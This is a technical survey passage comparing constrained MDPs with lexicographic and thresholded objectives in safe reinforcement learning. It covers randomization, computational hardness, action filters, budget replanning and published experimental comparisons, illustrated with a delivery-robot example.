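Expected utility theory characterizes the preferences over lotteries that amount to maximizing the average of a single number. One of its axioms, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better. Formally, for any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and any probability $w$ below 1, $q$ is at least as good as $r$ exactly when $wp+(1-w)q$ is at least as good as $wp+(1-w)r$.

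A budget on expected cost violates this. With $d=1$, the corridor beats the detour because both are feasible and the corridor has the higher reward. But an even mixture of the corridor and the shortcut has an expected cost of 1.5, which is over budget, while an even mixture of the detour and the shortcut has an expected cost of 1, which is within it. Mixing each option with the shortcut therefore reverses their ranking.

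This reversal makes randomization worthwhile. The corridor beats the detour on reward and the shortcut on safety, yet an even mixture of the detour and the shortcut beats the corridor on reward. Independence would rule this out. Starting from a certain corridor, replacing half of the probability with the shortcut would make the lottery worse, and replacing the other half with the detour would make it worse again, so the mixture would be worse than the corridor.

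The second axiom at issue, continuity, requires that if $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Let $p$ be the even mixture, $q$ the detour and $r$ the shortcut. Adding any chance of $r$ to $p$ pushes the cost above 1 and makes the result worse than the detour. Without $r$, the result is $p$, which is better than the detour. No mixture is exactly as good as the detour, so continuity fails too.

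Shakerinava and colleagues state that constrained MDPs violate both axioms, citing 2023 work by Bowling and colleagues. The examples above also apply to a thresholded lexicographic objective, which ranks all of these options the same way. A strict lexicographic ordering violates only continuity. It satisfies independence because the expected cost and reward of a mixture are averages. Mixing two options with the same third option shrinks the differences between them but doesn't change which has lower cost or higher reward.

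Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, who proved that preferences over lotteries that are complete, transitive and satisfy independence can be represented by comparing lists of expected utilities lexicographically. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, a single expected utility is enough, which is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a strict lexicographic ordering from a "Safety First" axiom, under which any lottery with a positive probability of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than any safe lottery.

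A threshold doesn't fit Hausner's theorem because the clipped expected cost is not an average over outcomes. The value of making one outcome slightly safer therefore depends on how much the lottery's other outcomes add to the expected cost.

### When a deterministic policy is enough

Independence implies that a mixture is never better than the best of its parts, so an agent whose preferences satisfy independence has no reason to randomize between policies. This is consistent with the earlier result that a deterministic optimal policy always exists under strict ordering with suitable discounting.

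The condition on discounting is important. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies agents that first maximize the probability of ever reaching a target and then minimize discounted cost. This ordering is strict, but its first objective is undiscounted. The paper connects the search for the best stationary deterministic policy to the NP-complete problem of finding a path that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once.

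Suppose a robot stands at a junction, where waiting is free and crossing costs 1 and completes the delivery. Its first objective is to complete the delivery eventually, and its second is to minimize expected cost with a discount factor of 0.9. The only stationary deterministic policy that completes the delivery crosses at once, at a cost of 1. If the robot instead crosses with probability 0.01 at each step, it still completes the delivery with probability one, but its expected discounted cost is only about 0.09. Smaller positive probabilities lower the cost further, so no policy is optimal. If the first objective were discounted, waiting would reduce it, and the robot would cross at once.

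Randomization also doesn't help under the clipped per-episode objective. This objective clips each episode's cost before averaging, so a mixture's expected clipped cost is the weighted average of its policies' expected clipped costs. With $d=1$, the expected clipped cost is 1 for the detour and the corridor, 2.9 for the shortcut and 1.95 for the even mixture. The mixture no longer ties with the corridor, which is now the best policy. Once the state includes the cost so far, the objective is a strict ordering of two ordinary expected sums. If the running cost can take only finitely many values and episodes have a time limit, some deterministic policy is optimal.

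This holds only if the agent has to make the expected excess as small as possible. A chance constraint with a positive tolerance brings back a budget and the need to randomize. Suppose at most 5% of trips may cost more than 1. The shortcut costs more than 1 on 10% of trips, so the best single route is the corridor. Choosing each route with probability 1/2 reduces that share to exactly 5% and earns 8.25.

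### Finding the best deterministic policy

Requiring a deterministic policy also makes the computation harder. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Feinberg proved that finding an optimal deterministic policy for a constrained discounted problem is NP-hard.

Extending the delivery example from two legs to 50 shows why the best deterministic policy can be hard to find. Each leg has its own extra cost and extra reward for the fast route, and a deterministic robot has to choose the most valuable set of fast legs that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, which is NP-hard. The problem becomes easy if the robot can randomize, because taking the fast route with some probability is like packing a fraction of an item. The robot ranks the legs by extra reward per unit of extra cost and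 takes the fast route on each in turn until the next leg no longer fits the budget. On that leg, it takes the fast route with the probability that uses up the remaining budget in expectation.

Good approximations are easier to find. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an algorithm for one budget that stays within it and loses at most a chosen amount $\epsilon$ of reward. It works as follows:

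1. Reverse the problem: minimize cost subject to a demand for a certain amount of reward.
2. Add the demand to the state. When the agent acts, it sets a demand for each possible next state so that the immediate reward and the average of these demands together cover the current demand.
3. Round the demands down to a grid so that only a manageable number remain.

Because the algorithm rounds rewards but not costs, rounding errors reduce the reward but do not push the cost over the budget. The guarantee holds only if the size of the rewards grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. For nonnegative rewards, a second version instead loses at most a chosen fraction of the optimal reward. A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. Here the bound on running time grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound by 128.

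The earlier proof with graph tours shows that even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard with two or more budgets. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore relaxes the budgets instead of the reward. The algorithm returns a policy that earns at least the optimal reward for the original budgets but may exceed each budget by up to $\epsilon$. The number of constraints must be constant, and costs must grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm's running-time bound grows with the seventh power of the number of steps for one budget and with the thirteenth power for two. If the number of constraints can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, even finding a policy that exceeds the budgets by at most $\epsilon$ is NP-hard.

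The 2024 guarantee is better for a designer who ranks safety first and has only one budget, because no extra reward makes up for exceeding that budget. With several budgets, the designer can lower each one by $\epsilon$ and run the 2025 algorithm, and the resulting policy will meet the original budgets. But the reward guarantee then applies to the lowered budgets, and there may be no policy that meets them all.

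The reward lost by giving up randomization depends on how much a single decision can change the total. When one budget applies, the optimal randomized policy mixes two deterministic policies that differ in one state, and at least one of them is within the budget. The loss is therefore at most the difference in reward between those two. Suppose the robot makes 11 deliveries per episode with a total budget of 11, and its state records which delivery it is on. The optimal randomized policy earns 88, while a deterministic policy can earn 86.5 by taking the shortcut five times, the corridor once and the detour five times. The loss of 1.5 is the same as for a single trip, but it is less than 2% of the reward instead of 19%. With 10 deliveries and a budget of 10, five shortcuts and five detours earn 80, the same as the optimal randomized policy.

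### Lotteries and accountability

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises a practical objection to randomized policies. If a website rolls a die to choose what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and whether anyone can reproduce or explain it. The post suggests that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers help reproduce a decision, but not explain it or establish who is accountable for it. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Röpke and colleagues add that a randomized policy can be better on average in every objective and still have catastrophic outcomes.

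The robot gives up 1.5 units of reward per trip by taking the corridor, so the objection to randomizing has to be worth more than that. The strength of the objection depends on what the cost measures. If the cost is scratched paintwork and one company owns all the robots, only the total matters. The company can treat the coin as a way to spend a repair budget, without having to justify each toss.

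Randomizing is harder to defend if the cost is injury to passers-by. The even mixture causes a serious accident on 5% of trips, compared with none for the corridor. Someone hurt on the shortcut could object that the robot had a safer route and no reason to reject it on that trip. But most of this objection is to the budget on average cost rather than to randomization. With a budget of 2, a deterministic robot would take the shortcut every time and have twice as many accidents. A designer who finds 5% unacceptable should limit the cost of single episodes or the probability of an accident, because forbidding randomization doesn't protect anyone if the budget still allows the shortcut.

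If the average cost is the right thing to limit and the only objection is to choosing at random, the robot can follow a fixed schedule. Alternating between the shortcut and the detour also gives an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 8, and anyone can check afterwards which route was due. If the shortcut is safer on some days, the robot should take it on those days instead of simply alternating, which lowers the cost and gives a reason for each choice.

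Once the coin or the schedule has selected the shortcut, the expected cost of that trip is 2. A rule that applied the budget of 1 again just before departure would therefore send the robot down the corridor instead.

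## Checking the threshold at the start or in every state

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning checks the expected remaining cost against its budget in every state, whereas a constrained MDP applies the budget only at the start. In the coin example, checking in every state is more cautious, because the second check after the toss rules out the shortcut. In some problems, however, it lets the agent use its budget more than once.

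### The action filter

For each action $a$ in the current state $s$, the agent has an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the cost it will pay on objective $i$ from now until the end of the episode. Costs it has already paid do not count. *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Alessandro Giuseppi and Antonio Pietrabissa, filters the actions as follows:

1. Begin with all the actions available in the state.
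2. Discard every action whose $Q_1(s,a)$ is above the budget $d_1$ of the most important constraint.
3. Apply the next constraint to the actions that remain, and continue down the ranking.
4. If a constraint would eliminate all the remaining actions, stop and take the one with the lowest expected cost on that constraint.
5. If some actions pass every constraint, take the one with the highest expected reward.

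The agent repeats the procedure at the next step with the same budgets. Tercan and Prabhu describe the same loop with a test for acceptable actions that can be swapped, so it covers both the fixed thresholds of Gábor and colleagues and the slack of Li and Czarnecki.

The remaining cost depends on what the agent does later, so estimates of it have to assume how the agent will behave. Suppose a robot makes a delivery with two legs and a total cost budget of 1. On each leg, it chooses between a quick option (cost 1, reward 5) and a slower one (cost 0, reward 3). The best plan within the budget takes the quick option once, for a total reward of 8.

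The result is correct if the estimates assume that the robot will keep using the filter. On the second leg, both options pass and the robot takes the quick one. On the first leg, the quick option therefore has a remaining cost of 2 and fails, while the other has a remaining cost of 1 and passes. The total cost is 1.

If the estimates assume the safest possible behavior from the next step on, the quick option has an estimated remaining cost of 1 on the first leg and passes. It passes again on the second leg, which brings the total cost to 2. With ten such legs, the robot would take the quick option every time and incur a total cost of 10 against a budget of 1.

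In Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's method, the network for each cost is trained to minimize that cost alone. It therefore estimates the future cost of acting only to keep that cost low, which is not how the agent goes on to act. Their formulas define the estimates for the policy the agent follows, so the networks match the formulas only if that policy behaves the same way as the cost-minimizing one.

### Why the filter should be stricter

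Giuseppi and Pietrabissa argue that the lexicographic approach is conservative. Let $V_C^\pi(s)$ be the expected remaining cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ the probability of starting there. The constrained MDP requires only that the average over starting states meets the budget:

$$\sum_s\mu(s)\,V_C^\pi(s)\le d.$$

In their view, the lexicographic method solves a problem with a different constraint:

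$$V_C^\pi(s)\le d\quad\text{for every state } s.$$

A policy that meets the every-state constraint also meets the average one, because an average of numbers no larger than $d$ is no larger than $d$. But a policy can meet the average constraint and violate the every-state one, so the every-state problem has fewer feasible policies, and its best reward can be lower but not higher.

The stricter check can lower the expected reward. On one trip in ten, the robot finds a crowd on a ramp. It can turn back (cost 0, reward 0) or push through (cost 5, reward 10). All other trips have cost 0. Pushing through adds only 0.5 to the expected cost at the start, so a budget of 1 allows it, and it adds 1 to the expected reward. On the ramp, however, the filter compares the cost of 5 with the budget of 1, so the robot turns back. The people on the ramp would presumably prefer the filter, but an owner who pays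 for damage across the whole fleet would prefer to check only the expected cost at the start.

The every-state constraint also covers states that the agent never visits. If the map includes a collapsed bridge from which every route costs 3, no policy meets a budget of 1 in every state, even if the robot never starts on the bridge or goes there. A more sensible constraint applies only in states that the policy can reach.

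### A case where the filter is too lax

Now suppose the first leg of the delivery is forced and costs 1. On the second leg, the robot chooses between the same two options as before, and the total budget is still 1.

| Option on the second leg | Reward | Cost of the second leg | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cheap | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The constrained optimum is the cheap option, because the quick one takes the total cost over the budget of 1. The thresholded lexicographic objective also selects the cheap option when it measures cost from the start, because the clipped safety values are −1 for cheap and −2 for quick. But when the threshold is checked in every state, the filter on the second leg compares only the remaining cost with the budget. That cost is 0 for cheap and 1 for quick, so both options pass. The robot takes the quick one for its higher reward, and the total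 cost is 2. The check at the start cannot prevent this, because the robot has only one action there.

The every-state problem gives the right answer in this example. Only the low-cost option keeps the cost from the start within 1, and it also meets the budget on the second leg. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa state that if the every-state problem has a feasible policy, the lexicographically optimal solution solves it. Here a feasible policy exists, but the filter returns a different policy. Their comparison of the two constraints is correct, but the filter does not always enforce the stricter one.

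The gap is in the step from the filter to an optimal policy, where they rely on standard convergence results for dynamic programming and reinforcement learning. Those results use the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation does not hold for thresholded objectives. The forced leg shows why. Remaining costs of 0 and 1 on the second leg both clip to 1, but one leg earlier the totals are 1 and 2, which clip to different values. The clipped value at the start therefore cannot be calculated from the clipped value on the second leg.

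Clipping in every state, as Gábor and colleagues do, doesn't help here. Both options have a clipped cost of 1 on the second leg, so both appear to cost 2 from the start, and the robot can't tell that the lower-cost option would have met the budget.

If the estimates exactly reflect the agent's later behavior, and there is one cost and a time limit on episodes, the expected cost under the filter is at most $c^*+d$, where $c^*$ is the lowest attainable expected cost and $d$ is the budget. In any state where some action passes the filter, the expected remaining cost is at most $d$. Where none passes, the agent takes the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, so if the excess over the lowest attainable cost is at most $d$ in every possible next state, it is also at most $d$ in the current one. Working backward from the end of the episode extends this bound to the start. When the budget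 is feasible, the expected cost can therefore reach at most twice the budget, as it does in the example with the forced leg. Estimates that assume the safest continuation have no such guarantee, as the ten-leg delivery showed.

### No policy is best from every state

No policy for the forced-leg problem is optimal from every state, as Tercan and Prabhu's definition requires. The cheap option is best from the start, but the quick option is best if the second leg is treated as a new problem with a budget of 1. Mixing the two doesn't help, because any chance of taking the quick option exceeds the budget measured from the start, and any chance of taking the cheap option gives up reward on the second leg. The same is true of the constrained MDP.

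Strict lexicographic ordering avoids the conflict, because the robot takes the cheap option in both cases. Shakerinava and colleagues build on an axiom that captures the difference. Under "memorylessness", a past event does not change which of two possible futures is better, unless it is an event after which nothing matters any more. They prove that preferences satisfy this axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and independence, exactly when lists of utilities represent them lexicographically and follow a recursive rule:

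$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

Here $e\cdot\tau$ is an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$, $r(e)$ is a list of rewards, and the matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces a discount factor. With this rule, an agent can plan backward from the end without keeping track of the past.

Preferences with a threshold violate memorylessness, because how an agent ranks two options can depend on what has already happened. With a budget of 1, the agent prefers the quick option to the cheap one if nothing has happened yet, but prefers the cheap one after an event that cost 1. An agent that has to respect the threshold over the whole episode therefore needs some record of the cost it has already incurred.

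### Re-solving the problem midway

The same error can occur without a filter. Many planners replan during an episode, for example when a robot discovers that a door is locked. If the robot finishes the forced leg and then solves the constrained MDP again with the original budget of 1, even an exact solver will select the quick option.

The standard counterexample comes from *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996). *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyzes it in detail. The process starts in state $x$, and the expected long-run share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. With probability 1/2, the process enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state $y$, where the agent makes its only choice. Action $a$ leads to a region that earns \$10 per step. Action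 $b$ leads to a region that earns \$20 per step, but where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states.

From $x$, planning to take $b$ would give an expected share of $0.5\times20\%+0.5\times10\%=15\%$, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan to take $a$. But if the process started in $y$, action $b$ would meet the limit and earn more.

Chong and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing the limit. In $y$, the original plan is optimal for a limit of 5%, which is what remains once the other branch has used its share. The corresponding calculation for an episode's total cost is simple. Let $p$ be the probability that an episode passes through $y$, $k$ the expected cost it has paid by then, and $m$ the expected total cost of episodes that miss $y$. If the rest of the plan stays fixed and there is no discounting, the budget left in $y$ is

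$$d_y=\frac{d-(1-p)\,m}{p}-k.$$

| Example | $d$ | $p$ | $m$ | $k$ | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second leg after the forced one | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| Crowd on the ramp | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Coin has selected the shortcut | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Haviv's state $y$ | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

In Haviv's example, $k$ is 0 because a few early steps have no effect on a long-run average.

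A robot can also re-plan using the Lagrange multiplier. Chong and colleagues prove that, under their optimality conditions, the same multiplier supports the original policy in every state it can reach, although the remaining budget differs from state to state. In the forced-leg problem, a multiplier of 3 gives the quick option a score of $5-3=2$ and the low-cost option a score of 3, so the robot correctly takes the low-cost one. A robot that re-plans could therefore keep the multiplier fixed and ignore the budget. If several actions tied, it would still need the probabilities from the original plan.

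### Should earlier bad luck tighten the limit?

Reducing the budget after the forced leg seems reasonable, because the robot has already caused that cost on this trip. Haviv's example is harder to accept, because the region with 20% bad states makes $b$ unacceptable even though the process can no longer enter that region once it is in $y$. Chong and colleagues connect this to Shapiro's requirement of time consistency, that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent knows cannot happen.

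Unlikely branches create the opposite problem. In another of Chong and colleagues' examples, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If the chance of winning the lottery is below 1/11, the optimal plan after a win is to squander all the money, because a win is so unlikely that going broke after it hardly affects the average. At a 1% chance, their formula sets the limit after a win at 1,020% of the time, so the limit no longer restricts what the person does.

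Haviv's remedy was to apply the limit to each realized path. A policy is then feasible at the start exactly when it is feasible in every state it can reach, and the lottery winner may no longer waste the money. But no policy meets this limit in Haviv's example, because half of all paths enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does.

Chong and colleagues propose to constrain only the consequences of decisions. The region the agent cannot avoid would have no limit, the other two would each have a limit of 12.5%, and the agent would take $b$. Taken literally, this principle would also exempt the forced leg and let the robot take the quick option. That is reasonable if the budget limits the harm the robot's choices add, but the forced leg has to count if the budget limits something that accumulates regardless of fault, such as a radiation dose or wear on a part.

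### Carrying the remaining budget

Adding the accumulated cost to the state fixes the forced-leg case. The robot reaches the second leg with a remaining budget of 0, so the filter compares remaining costs with 0 instead of 1. It then rejects the quick option and keeps the lower-cost one.

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's networks could work this way without retraining, since their method accepts new budgets at any time. The agent would only have to update the remaining budget, as in Sauté RL. In the ten-leg delivery, the robot would then take the quick option once and the cheap one nine times. But it might choose the wrong leg for the quick option. The reward network learns without any constraint, so the agent would use its budget on the first leg even if the quick option were worth far more on the last.

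Carrying the actual remaining budget does not reproduce a limit on expected cost. On the crowded ramp, the robot has spent nothing and has a budget of 1 left, so it still turns back, although the start-state budget would let it push through. To match the expected criterion, the agent has to assign a budget $b(s')$ to each possible next state before it knows which one will occur, so that

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')\le b(s).$$

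The agent could assign 10 to the ramp and 0 to the other trips, which averages 1. McMahan's algorithm for deterministic policies assigns demands for reward in the same way. This makes the planning problem larger, because the agent has to choose the assignments as well as the actions.

### Dividing slack among states

Slack can cause a similar problem when an algorithm applies it state by state. Wray and colleagues' lexicographic value iteration first finds the best attainable value of the most important objective in every state. It then keeps the actions whose values are within a local slack $\eta$ of the best and optimizes the next objective over them.

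An agent may use the local slack at every step, so the losses add up. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total loss is at most

$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Wray and colleagues therefore set the local slack to $\eta=(1-\gamma)\delta$, which keeps the total loss within the designer's slack $\delta$ even in the worst case, where the agent gives up as much as $\eta$ allows in every state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=1$, the local slack is only 0.01.

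Suppose an agent makes just one real choice, at the start. One option has a cost 0.5 higher than the safest option and an extra reward of 1,000. A total slack of 1 allows this option, but a local slack of 0.01 rules it out, and the slack in all the later states goes unused. The extra reward could be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to the loss. Miura and colleagues credit Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein with the general result that policies from this method can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal policy.

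Raising the local slack to 1 would allow the option, but the total loss could then reach 100 in a problem with many choices. Without the safe value of $\eta$, the method loses its guarantee, but Tercan and Prabhu report that Pineda and colleagues still considered it useful in practice.

Setting preferences by state is useful when the ranking of objectives should depend on the state, as it can in Wray and colleagues' model. In their semi-autonomous driving example, when the driver is tired, the first objective is to use roads the car can drive by itself, with no slack, while travel time comes first when the driver is alert. A designer cannot express this with a single budget on expected cost at the start without defining separate costs for the two conditions.

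### Experiments with local slack

Miura and colleagues compared lexicographic value iteration with optimal policies from CM-Map, which applies slack to the total cost from the start. They used three simulated domains:

| Domain | Objectives in order of importance | Result of local slack |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue on a 4 × 4 grid | Rescue time, fuel | Sudden jumps in both objectives as the slack changed |
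| Racing car on three tracks | Steps to finish, changes of velocity, unsafe locations entered | Similar values, but more fluctuation on two tracks |
| Hybrid car driving from Amherst to Northampton | Travel time, energy, engine switches | A trend similar to that on the two tracks |

In the rescue problem, one survivor is known to be three moves from the vehicle, and half of the grid's locations may contain others. As the slack on rescue time grew, the optimal policies gradually became slower and used less fuel, while the policies from lexicographic value iteration changed abruptly. With enough slack, both kinds of policy minimized fuel use.

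On the remaining racetrack, an open one, lexicographic value iteration did not give up any time to improve the other two objectives. This is surprising, since the same slack allows a larger loss of time when it applies in each state than when it applies to the total. The values for the other two objectives were still close to optimal. The average harm from local slack in these domains was apparently far smaller than the theoretical worst case.

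Part of the difference may come from randomization, which only CM-Map allows. A deterministic method has to jump from one policy to another as the slack changes. Optimal policies can also fluctuate because more slack on the first objective can improve the second, which then tightens the limit under which the agent optimizes the third.

The 5 × 5 rescue grids with the same share of uncertain locations had about 89 million states. Plain linear programs solved none of 30 instances within the limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. With a slack of 0.1, the best search variant solved 28. Miura and colleagues timed only the optimal solvers, so their results do not show how much time local slack would save.

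### A maze with a distant goal

Tercan and Prabhu describe a maze in which a fixed threshold fails because of discounting. The most important objective gives a reward only for reaching a goal, and the next is to avoid bad tiles. The direct path to the goal takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while a path that avoids bad tiles takes four.

Suppose the goal is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. If the threshold is 10, only the final move into the goal can meet it. In every other state, no action meets the threshold, so the agent maximizes the first objective alone and crosses the bad tile.

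Lowering the threshold to 7.29, the discounted value of the clean path from the start, creates a new problem. When the agent is one move from the goal, entering it is worth 10, but bumping into a wall first is worth 9, which also meets the threshold. Neither action touches a bad tile, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal and may bump into the wall forever. Tercan and Prabhu note that the threshold doesn't help without discounting either, because every action then has the same value as long as the agent could still reach the goal later.

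A threshold of 7.29 that is checked only at the start would give the right path. So would a threshold that rises as the agent approaches the goal. If the agent divides the threshold by 0.9 after each move, it rises from 7.29 to 8.1, then 9, then 10, and the clean path meets it exactly at every step. A path that bumps into the wall before the last move would fall short of it.

Tercan and Prabhu distinguish two kinds of failure, and this maze is an example of one. They credit Vamplew and colleagues with finding the other, in which the agent collects reward on the constrained objective along the way and the algorithm ignores the reward already collected. The forced leg is an example of that second kind, with costs instead of rewards.

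### Which differences belong to the objective

When the conditions for equivalence hold, exact solutions of the two formulations agree. Under either one, the robot takes the low-cost option after the forced leg and may push through the crowd on the ramp. The filter's errors, the losses from local slack and the failure in the maze all come from algorithms that apply a fixed number in every state. The objectives themselves differ only in how they treat budgets that no policy can meet. In both, the best policy depends on the starting state.

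A designer may still want a limit in every state, for example to protect the people on the ramp. Either formulation can express this if a policy's cost is defined as its highest expected remaining cost in any state it can reach. A constrained problem can require this number to be at most $d$, and a thresholded objective can clip it at $d$. The earlier proof of equivalence still applies, because it works for any number assigned to a policy. Both formulations would then make the robot turn back on the ramp and take the low-cost option after the forced leg, whereas the action filter gives the correct action only on the ramp.

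## Experiments that compare the two approaches

If a budget is feasible and both formulations use the same cost and the same set of policies, their exact solutions agree. An experiment under these conditions can show which learning algorithm gets closer to the solution, but not that one formulation is better. In an early comparison, Skalse and colleagues (2022) changed both the problem and the algorithm, which makes their results harder to interpret.

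### Lexicographic learners against constrained learners

Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic learners with three constrained ones. Of the lexicographic learners, LDQN is a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network. LA2C and LPPO are versions of A2C and PPO, two standard algorithms that adjust the policy directly. The constrained learners were RCPO, AproPO and an actor-critic method with a value-at-risk constraint (VaR_AC). They ran each algorithm ten times in each of three simulated environments.

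The table shows the problem each learner had to solve and the exact solution for the delivery robot. The limits for the robot are invented.

| Learner | Problem | Exact solution for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| LDQN, LA2C, LPPO | Minimize cost, then maximize reward | Detour: reward 6, expected cost 0 |
| RCPO | Maximize reward with expected cost at most 1 | Even mixture of detour and shortcut: reward 8, expected cost 1 |
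| VaR_AC | Maximize reward with a cost above 1 on at most 10% of trips | Shortcut: reward 10, expected cost 2 |
| AproPO | Find a policy with expected reward at least 6 and expected cost at most 1 | Any policy within both bounds, such as the corridor |

Even perfect learners would earn different rewards at different costs, so the results do not show which formulation is better. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms produce slightly different kinds of policies, but consider them similar enough to compare. The main text of their paper does not give the cost limits, so a reader cannot tell whether a constrained learner with a high cost exceeded its limit or stayed within it.

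In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. Every learner except VaR_AC found a fairly safe policy. Among the safer learners, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as learners that ignored the cost. RCPO and AproPO came next, and LA2C and LPPO earned less because they reduced the cost further. LA2C and LPPO therefore did better than LDQN under the strict ordering they were trained for.

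In GridNav, the agent has to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares, and at each step it moves in a random direction with probability 0.1. LDQN was the safest learner but earned no reward. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about as safe as one another. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, VaR_AC a fairly high one and RCPO a low one, while AproPO did badly on both safety and reward. A strict lexicographic ordering that puts safety first still ranks LDQN at the top if its cost is even slightly lower than the others'. With a cost threshold just above the costs of LA2C and LPPO, those two would rank above LDQN.

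In Intersection, a car has to cross dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. All the learners had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. Their rewards still improved, and LA2C and RCPO earned roughly the same reward as the learners that ignored collisions. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because a lexicographic learner that can't improve the first objective still optimizes the second.

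That is the right behavior only if the collisions are unavoidable. The plots for Intersection cover about 20,000 environment interactions, versus about 1 million for CartSafe and 4 million for GridNav, so longer training might have produced safer driving. If a learner's collision rate can still fall but the algorithm treats it as the minimum, the learner will start optimizing reward too early. RCPO obtained about as much reward as LA2C, so a lexicographic objective wasn't necessary for this result either.

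### LexiSafe and learning from recorded data

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies offline learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded data. Its single-cost method alternates between two phases. The first minimizes cost, and the second maximizes reward while a Lagrange multiplier penalizes expected cost above a limit $\kappa$. In both phases, the policy must stay close to the one that produced the data.

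The second phase is a constrained MDP with budget $\kappa$ and an extra condition on closeness to the data, so the comparison with other constrained methods is mostly between different ways of solving similar problems. Yang and colleagues bound the cost of the policy from the first phase and the reward lost by the final policy, but not the final policy's cost, which has to be checked in experiments.

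They compared the method with five others on 12 simulated control tasks, using five training runs and 250 test episodes per task. They divided each mean cost by $\kappa$ and counted a policy as safe if the result was below 1. Averaging their published results over all 12 tasks gives:

| Method | Mean normalized reward | Mean cost divided by $\kappa$ | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 | 12 |
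| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 | 12 |
| BC-Safe | 0.61 | 0.70 | 9 |
| COptiDICE | 0.52 | 2.45 | 4 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 | 12 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 0.93 | 7 |

The paper's average costs for BC-Safe, which imitates safe recorded behavior, do not match its results for individual tasks. The table uses the individual results.

LexiSafe, LSPC-O and FISOR met the limit on every task. If all costs below $\kappa$ count as equally safe, LexiSafe ranks first because it has the highest average reward. If the methods were ranked strictly by average cost, FISOR would come first and LexiSafe third. The scoring in *LexiSafe* therefore follows the thresholded objective, although the paper describes its hierarchy as strict.

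LexiSafe's lead over LSPC-O is small, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from two tasks, BallCircle and AntRun. The published table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so a reader cannot tell whether a difference of 0.05 is more than noise.

The methods did not all have the same safety target. FISOR uses hard constraints, so its target cost is lower than that of a method that may use the whole budget $\kappa$, and its lower reward is partly due to this stricter target. Yang and colleagues do not give the numerical value of $\kappa$ for any task, so it is hard to tell how strict the limits were.

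The scores are also based only on average costs. On SwimmerVel, LexiSafe's mean cost was 92% of the limit, which counts as safe even if many episodes exceeded the limit. Many episodes did exceed it for one method in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's CarGoal1 results.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used a driving simulator with separate costs for crashes and speeding. They trained a version of LexiSafe that handles several costs, first with crashes ranked above speeding and then with the ranking reversed. In both cases, training reduced the higher-ranked cost, then the other, and finally improved the reward with both limits met. If some policy meets all the limits, their order does not affect the optimal policy, so this experiment tests only the training sequence. Testing how the ranking affects the solution would require limits that no policy can meet together.

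The baseline in this experiment was a weighted sum instead of a constrained learner. Yang and colleagues fixed the weight on speeding at 1 and tried weights on crashes from 10 to 5,000, but none gave a satisfactory policy. With a large enough weight on crashes, an exact optimizer would minimize them before anything else, so the failure at high weights probably came from the learning algorithm or the recorded data. A Lagrangian learner, which adjusts both weights during training, would have been a closer comparison.

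### Three lexicographic learners with the same ranking

The experiments in *LPPG-RL* (2025) show how much results can vary between learners that have the same objectives in the same order. The method changes the policy only in directions that, to a first approximation, do not worsen any higher-ranked objective. A scheduler randomly chooses how many of the top-ranked objectives each update includes, so that training covers all of them.

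The main baselines were LPA, the projection method of Tercan and Prabhu, and LPPO. Neither is a constrained learner, and there was no common cost limit. In the simplest task, an agent has to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order. The returns after 1 million steps, averaged over ten training runs, were:

| Learner | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
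|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without its scheduler | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

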